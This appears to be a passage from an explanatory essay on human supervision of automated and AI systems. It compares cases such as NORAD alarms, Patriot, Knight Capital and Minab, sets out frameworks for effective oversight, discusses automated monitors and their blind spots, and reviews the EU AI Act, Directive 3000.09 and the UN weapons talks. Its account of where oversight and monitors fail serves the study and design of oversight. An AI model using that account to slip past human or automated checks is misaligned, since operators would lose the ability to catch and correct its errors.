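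The high frequency of errors in these experiments is a bigger problem. The AI was wrong on 23 of the 100 pictures in Fügener and colleagues' main experiment, and on 34 to 45 per cent of the animations in Li and Steyvers'. If a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, about 90 per cent of people who see 100 decisions will see no mistakes. If the dot experiment were repeated with such a machine, its 110 participants would see about 11 errors in total, too few to measure how well they catch them. Participants who expect frequent errors also have more reason to stay alert than someone supervising a reliable machine. Their success rates therefore probably overstate how well people would do in rare emergencies.

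Most participants also worked for about an hour or less, for a few dollars, and risked only a small part of their pay. They did not have to act after months of uneventful watching or take responsibility for a death. Cummings and Guerlain's Navy personnel had more relevant experience, but they too were in a simulation and knew something was about to happen.

People supervising automated systems probably have the same poor self-knowledge in emergencies, because they get even less chance to correct it. The people sorting pictures had 100 attempts in an hour, far more practice than most supervisors ever get with a real emergency, and still could not tell which of the hard pictures they would get wrong.

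## The conditions under which supervision works

Some real supervisors caught serious errors within minutes, even though people show poor self-knowledge in experiments. Others missed an error that had been visible for years. Comparing the cases helps explain the difference.

### The cases side by side

Several entries in this table are judgements, especially those on feedback and on the harm from overriding a machine that was right.

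| Case | Intervention window | Volume | Independent information | Feedback | Power to stop | Cost of a wrong override | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Minutes | One alert | Weak, as radars could not yet see a missile | None on real attacks | Could report a false alarm | Half the warning time | Correct dismissal |
| NORAD alarms, 1979–80 | Minutes | About two conferences a week | Raw sensor data | Frequent false indications | Could declare the warning false | Some warning time | Errors caught within minutes |
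| Vincennes, 1988 | Under five minutes | One contact during a gun battle | Correct altitude on the ship's system, not used | Few real engagements | Captain decided | An attack on the ship | Airliner shot down, 290 dead |
| Patriot, 2003 | About a minute for the Tornado | 11 engagements in a month | Little, with poor links to other units | Training neglected false alarms | Could hold fire or abort | A missile gets through | Two friendly aircraft lost |
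| Gettysburg, 2024 | About a minute | Three jets targeted | Faulty identification and data link | Little joint practice | Cease-fire took almost five minutes | A missile hits the carrier | One jet lost |
| Lavender, by officers' accounts | Hours or more | Up to 37,000 names | Raw intelligence, seldom read | Unknown | Could refuse a name | A militant spared for now | Disputed |
| Minab school, 2026 | Over six years | Over 1,000 targets in a day | Recent images and a website, apparently unused | Results seldom checked | Could refuse the target | A delayed strike | Over 150 dead |
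| Knight, 2012 | 89 minutes, then seconds | 1,500 trades a second | Unread emails, unexplained positions | Few lessons from an earlier failure | Possible, but no procedure | Lost business | Over $460 million lost |
| Citigroup, 2022 | About 14 minutes | 711 warnings | Exposure figure in another system | Frequent needless warnings | Could cancel the order | A delayed hedge | $48 million lost |
| Quantitative funds, 2007 | Days | One main decision | Weak signs from other strategies | Noisy | Could sell, at bad prices | Missing the rebound | Holding would have been best |
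| Trade credit, 2018 | Weeks | Over 7,000 customers per lender | Staff's knowledge of obscure firms | Late payments within weeks | Could change each credit line | A late payment or lost sale | Fewer late payments |
| Freestyle chess, 2005–17 | Minutes per move | One game at a time | Several engines and own analysis | A result every game | Chose every move | Half a point or more | People helped, then stopped adding points |

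Neither the time available nor the formal power to stop distinguishes the successes from the failures. NORAD's officers needed only minutes, while the planners of the Minab strike had years, and almost everyone in the table had the power to stop.

Supervisors do better when they have information that does not depend on the machine's conclusion and check it in time. NORAD's officers, the trade credit staff and the early freestyle players all did this, and they also got frequent feedback. Citigroup's trader had independent information but used it ten minutes late, and he did not get frequent feedback. Petrov is the exception, since he had little independent evidence and was right largely because real attacks are so rare.

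The pattern is only suggestive. The table has too many failures because quiet successes, unlike disasters, usually don't lead to inquiries. Knowing the outcome also makes it easier to identify the clue that somebody should have checked. And independent information is useless to a crew with no time to consult it, as in the two cases where the crew had about a minute.

### Four conditions for an effective supervisor

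Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of supervision, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The supervisor can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button does not count.
- **Epistemic access.** The supervisor knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
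- **Self-control.** The supervisor can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The supervisor wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest gets in the way.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. On this account, a person who meets the first three is also morally responsible for the result. Someone who could not have known about an error, or could not have stopped it, is therefore not an effective supervisor and cannot fairly be blamed.

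### How much the human can contribute

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems by what the person can add to the machine's work. It uses a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. The paper calls a question "real" only if different answers can lead to different results, and stopping the program does not count as a result.

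In the table, *x* is the case to decide and *h*(*q*) is the person's answer to a question *q*.

| Type | Result | Example with the share program |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | *m*(*x*), which the machine works out alone, or nothing if the person stops it | The owner can halt the program |
| Endpoint action | *h*(*q*(*x*)), the person's answer to one question the machine has prepared | The owner picks one of three proposed trades |
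| Involved interaction | Depends on *h*(*q*₁), *h*(*q*₂) and so on, where each question can depend on earlier answers and nobody fixes their number in advance | The owner and program work out a trade together |

This does not follow the usual distinction between "in" and "on" the loop. An officer who can only approve or refuse a recommended target is in the loop. But refusing produces no alternative result, so the officer's role is trivial monitoring, the same type as that of someone who watches a program and can press a stop button.

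The mathematics does not fully describe people. A program that asks 20 fixed yes-or-no questions could in principle ask one question instead, with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible answers. The two are almost equivalent for a computer, but nobody can choose from a list of a million options. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge this and separately list practical failures, including fatigue, late warnings and poor training.

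One recommendation is that the law require at least endpoint action in high-stakes systems, and ideally involved interaction, because a person who contributes more often has more chances to notice a problem. But more frequent contributions also make it harder to trace a bad result to either the person or the machine.

### Testing both accounts against the cases

The next table applies both accounts to the cases with the clearest evidence. The classifications are an interpretation.

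| Case | Condition most clearly missing | Type of contribution |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD alarms | None | Trivial monitoring |
| Vincennes | Epistemic access | Involved interaction |
| Patriot | Epistemic access, and time to use causal power | Trivial monitoring in automatic mode |
| Minab school | Epistemic access | Trivial monitoring |
| Knight | Epistemic access, since staff did not know when to disconnect | Trivial monitoring |
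| Citigroup, once the sale began | Epistemic access | Trivial monitoring |
| Trade credit | None | Endpoint action |
| Freestyle chess by 2017 | None | Involved interaction |

The four conditions explain most of the failures. They also explain why loan officers in Zhejiang added less profit where their own interests differed from the lender's, a result that the comparison of cases leaves out. Those officers had power and knowledge, but their intentions were not entirely fitting.

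Freestyle chess is the clearest case that the conditions fail to explain. By 2017 the human players' contribution was hard to detect, although they still controlled every move, had plenty of information, and had strong reasons to win. The conditions describe the supervisor but do not compare the supervisor with the machine, and a person who meets all of them may have little to add to a much better player. The conditions could account for this case if the players' knowledge was no longer "sufficient", but if that term can always be adjusted after a failure, the conditions cannot predict one. They are more useful as a checklist for designers.

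The formal classification explains why the trade credit slider helped. Staff could replace the recommended credit line with a better one, whereas a veto would only have let them refuse it. The classification also explains why human approval of targets can add so little. But NORAD's officers did well with little more than a veto, and the Vincennes crew, who were deeply involved, made an error that the machine had not.

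A quick halt was all Knight needed, and it was the most a person could have contributed, because nobody could have answered a series of useful queries from the router at 1,500 trades a second. The recommendation to involve people more therefore suits slow decisions, such as loans, much better than fast ones.

### Judgement before launch

When nobody can intervene in time, an organisation can apply human judgement before the machine starts. Some autonomous drones in Ukraine are an extreme case. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so developers have built drones that can find and attack a target without a pilot. A crew chooses an area and launches the drone, and no one supervises it after that.

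New Scientist reported in October 2023 that Ukraine had begun to use such drones, which are designed to attack vehicles like tanks. It is hard to establish how common they are. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists say armed forces have used drones that strike independently, but only in a few instances.

Once the drone has left, the crew is neither "in" nor "on" the loop. It exercises its judgement beforehand, by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. That choice can matter more than the software's accuracy. Suppose a drone recognises 80 per cent of military vehicles, mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones, and attacks one of the vehicles it has classified as military. The chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle then depends on how many vehicles of each kind are in the area.

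| Area | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Chance that the drone attacks a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty stretch of the front | 20 | 1 | About 1 in 800 |
| The same area as 30 cars flee through it | 20 | 30 | About 1 in 28 |
| Edge of a town | 5 | 200 | About 1 in 2 |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows, so a commander who forbids launches near towns prevents many more mistakes than a modest improvement in image recognition would. But the middle row shows the weakness of judging in advance, because the commander's choice was sound at launch and became worse while the drone was in the air. A shorter flight time would reduce this risk. Enforcing the boundary also requires an accurate position for the drone, and jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as radio links.

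Trading provides better evidence for limits set in advance. Hard blocks stopped more than half of Citigroup's mistaken order, and they worked because a computer can measure an order's value exactly. A drone has no equally exact way to measure whether an area is free of civilians. Deciding in advance also does not make up for bad information, since the planners at Minab chose their target ahead of time from a database that was years out of date.

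### Designing and staffing for supervision

Defenders of human oversight can point out that most of the failures in the table had specific, fixable causes. NORAD's staff could not see their outgoing messages until the command gave them a display. Knight had no rule for disconnecting its router, and Minab's reviewers did not have the analyst's note. On this view, the failures show what happens when organisations neglect supervision, so they are not an argument against supervision itself.

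Some research supports these conditions. Sterz and colleagues cite De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), who studied staff screening calls about possible child abuse. The staff were less likely to follow a computer's risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. They had the details of each call, so they did not depend on the score alone. Sterz and colleagues add that practising on errors deliberately introduced into a system can make supervisors better at finding them.

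Good supervision takes staff time, which is often what organisations automate to save. It may also be unattainable for some jobs, as Hawley came to suspect of Patriot. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that when a machine is nearly always right, its supervisor can reasonably attend to something else.

The defenders are right about some systems, but an organisation should have to show that its own is one of them. Planting errors, as suggested for target reviewers, would test this. Without such a test, people can wait until a system fails and then say it was not "designed and staffed for" supervision.

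### Who takes the blame

Critics think that human oversight often makes matters worse, because it reassures the public about systems that nobody is really checking. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents, and concludes that most research finds people unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. A government can then adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and blame that person when the check fails.

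Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who protects a system by absorbing the blame for its failure, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's main example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators wrongly shut off emergency pumps that the automatic system had started, because they thought there was too much water. But the control room had no direct display of a water level that the automatic system could read, and the indicator that operators used instead was misleading. Early newspaper reports concentrated on human error.

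In a more recent case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before it. The driver faced all the criminal liability, although investigators had also criticised Uber's safety culture. The driver was partly at fault, having looked down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone. But an employer that asks someone to watch a car drive itself for long periods with nothing to do should expect lapses of attention.

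Blame sometimes falls on the organisation rather than the operator. Regulators penalised Citigroup's subsidiary and Knight, whereas investigators of the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns criticised individuals on duty, though they also identified failures of equipment and training. This may be because financial regulators can penalise a firm directly. If so, making organisations legally liable would address much of Elish's concern without removing the supervisor.

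Fear of blame can also affect how people supervise. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability may make people more attentive, but that someone who has to file a report after every override may let a decision stand even when they doubt it.

Green's evidence mostly concerns officials who judge an algorithm's individual predictions, so it counts less against supervision by a person who can stop the system. Green also does not recommend leaving algorithms unsupervised. Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public review and approval before starting. This is a sensible response to the critique, and defenders of oversight should want much the same test of whether oversight works.

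### Machines that watch machines

Another option is to have other machines do most of the monitoring. They can check every order without losing concentration and act within milliseconds. There is no serious alternative at the speed of Knight's router. For slower decisions, software can also select the cases that people need to see. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring system in which a separate tool sets aside clearly fair evaluations, leaving fewer for a person to review.

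In a method called conformal prediction, the machine produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The system acts on its own if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, people choose more accurately when they can pick only from this set.

The guarantee holds on average across cases, so with a 95 per cent guarantee, up to 50 sets in 1,000 may lack the right answer. If 30 of those contain a single wrong answer, the system will act on all 30 without asking anyone. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble those the designers used to set it up. It is therefore weakest in unfamiliar situations, which are the usual reason for having a human supervisor.

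An automated monitor can fail along with the system it monitors, as Citigroup's disabled alert did in 2021. A second model trained on the same data may also approve the first model's mistakes.

People can test an automated overseer at their own pace, using planted errors and random samples of decisions that it did not flag. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 such decisions thoroughly and finds no errors. If one in 100 were wrong, a sample of this size would be free of errors only about 5 per cent of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. To establish a rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the reviewer would need to check about 3,000 decisions with no errors. That is a lot of work, but it can be spread over time. For fast or numerous decisions, testing the overseer is a better use of people than asking them to watch a screen, provided that the overseer can stop the system by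 itself.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, obliges companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Sterz and colleagues explain that supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Organisations that use the system must ensure that supervisors have the necessary competence, training and authority.

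These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 would not cover most of the cases compared here, because the Act excludes purely military systems and its list of high-risk uses includes credit scores for individuals but not share trading.

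The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires American weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It explicitly allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, so a person need not approve each attack. Senior officials must normally approve such weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, although such systems can go wrong, as Patriot and Aegis have.

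| Condition | Article 14 and related duties | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time to intervene | No minimum | Weapon must finish within the intended time and area, or stop or seek further input |
| Manageable volume | No limit | No limit |
| Independent information | Must be able to interpret the output, but no separate source required | Clear information about the weapon's status, but no separate source required |
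| Feedback | Training, but no feedback on past decisions | Training and realistic testing |
| Power to stop | Override, reversal and a stop function | Clear procedures for switching functions off |
| Low cost of a wrong override | Stopping must leave the system in a safe state | Not directly addressed |

Both rules are clearest about the power to stop the system, which almost every supervisor in the comparison already had. Neither requires that supervisors have independent information, the factor that best separated the successes from the failures. The directive's limits on time and area are useful for weapons that nobody can supervise after launch. The European trading rules require more on speed than either of these rules does.

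European data protection law comes closer to addressing what information the person uses. It restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Chiodo and colleagues describe the 2023 SCHUFA case, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a loan decision as solely automated because the lender had relied heavily on an agency's credit score. Involving a person did not make the decision exempt if that person considered only the score.

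There is still no international treaty on autonomous weapons. When members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, seven proposed negotiating binding rules. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

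On 21 November they instead told an expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that members will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about 2 a.m. on the last night the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected, and that both were gone by 3.30. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

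The outcome therefore secures none of the conditions in the table. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and it continues to call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". A binding treaty that used that phrase would still have to specify how much time, information and authority the human needs. Some observers want to negotiate outside the convention, where one country could not block the text. Such a treaty would be easier to agree on, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the major military powers that opposed binding rules in Geneva would probably stay out.
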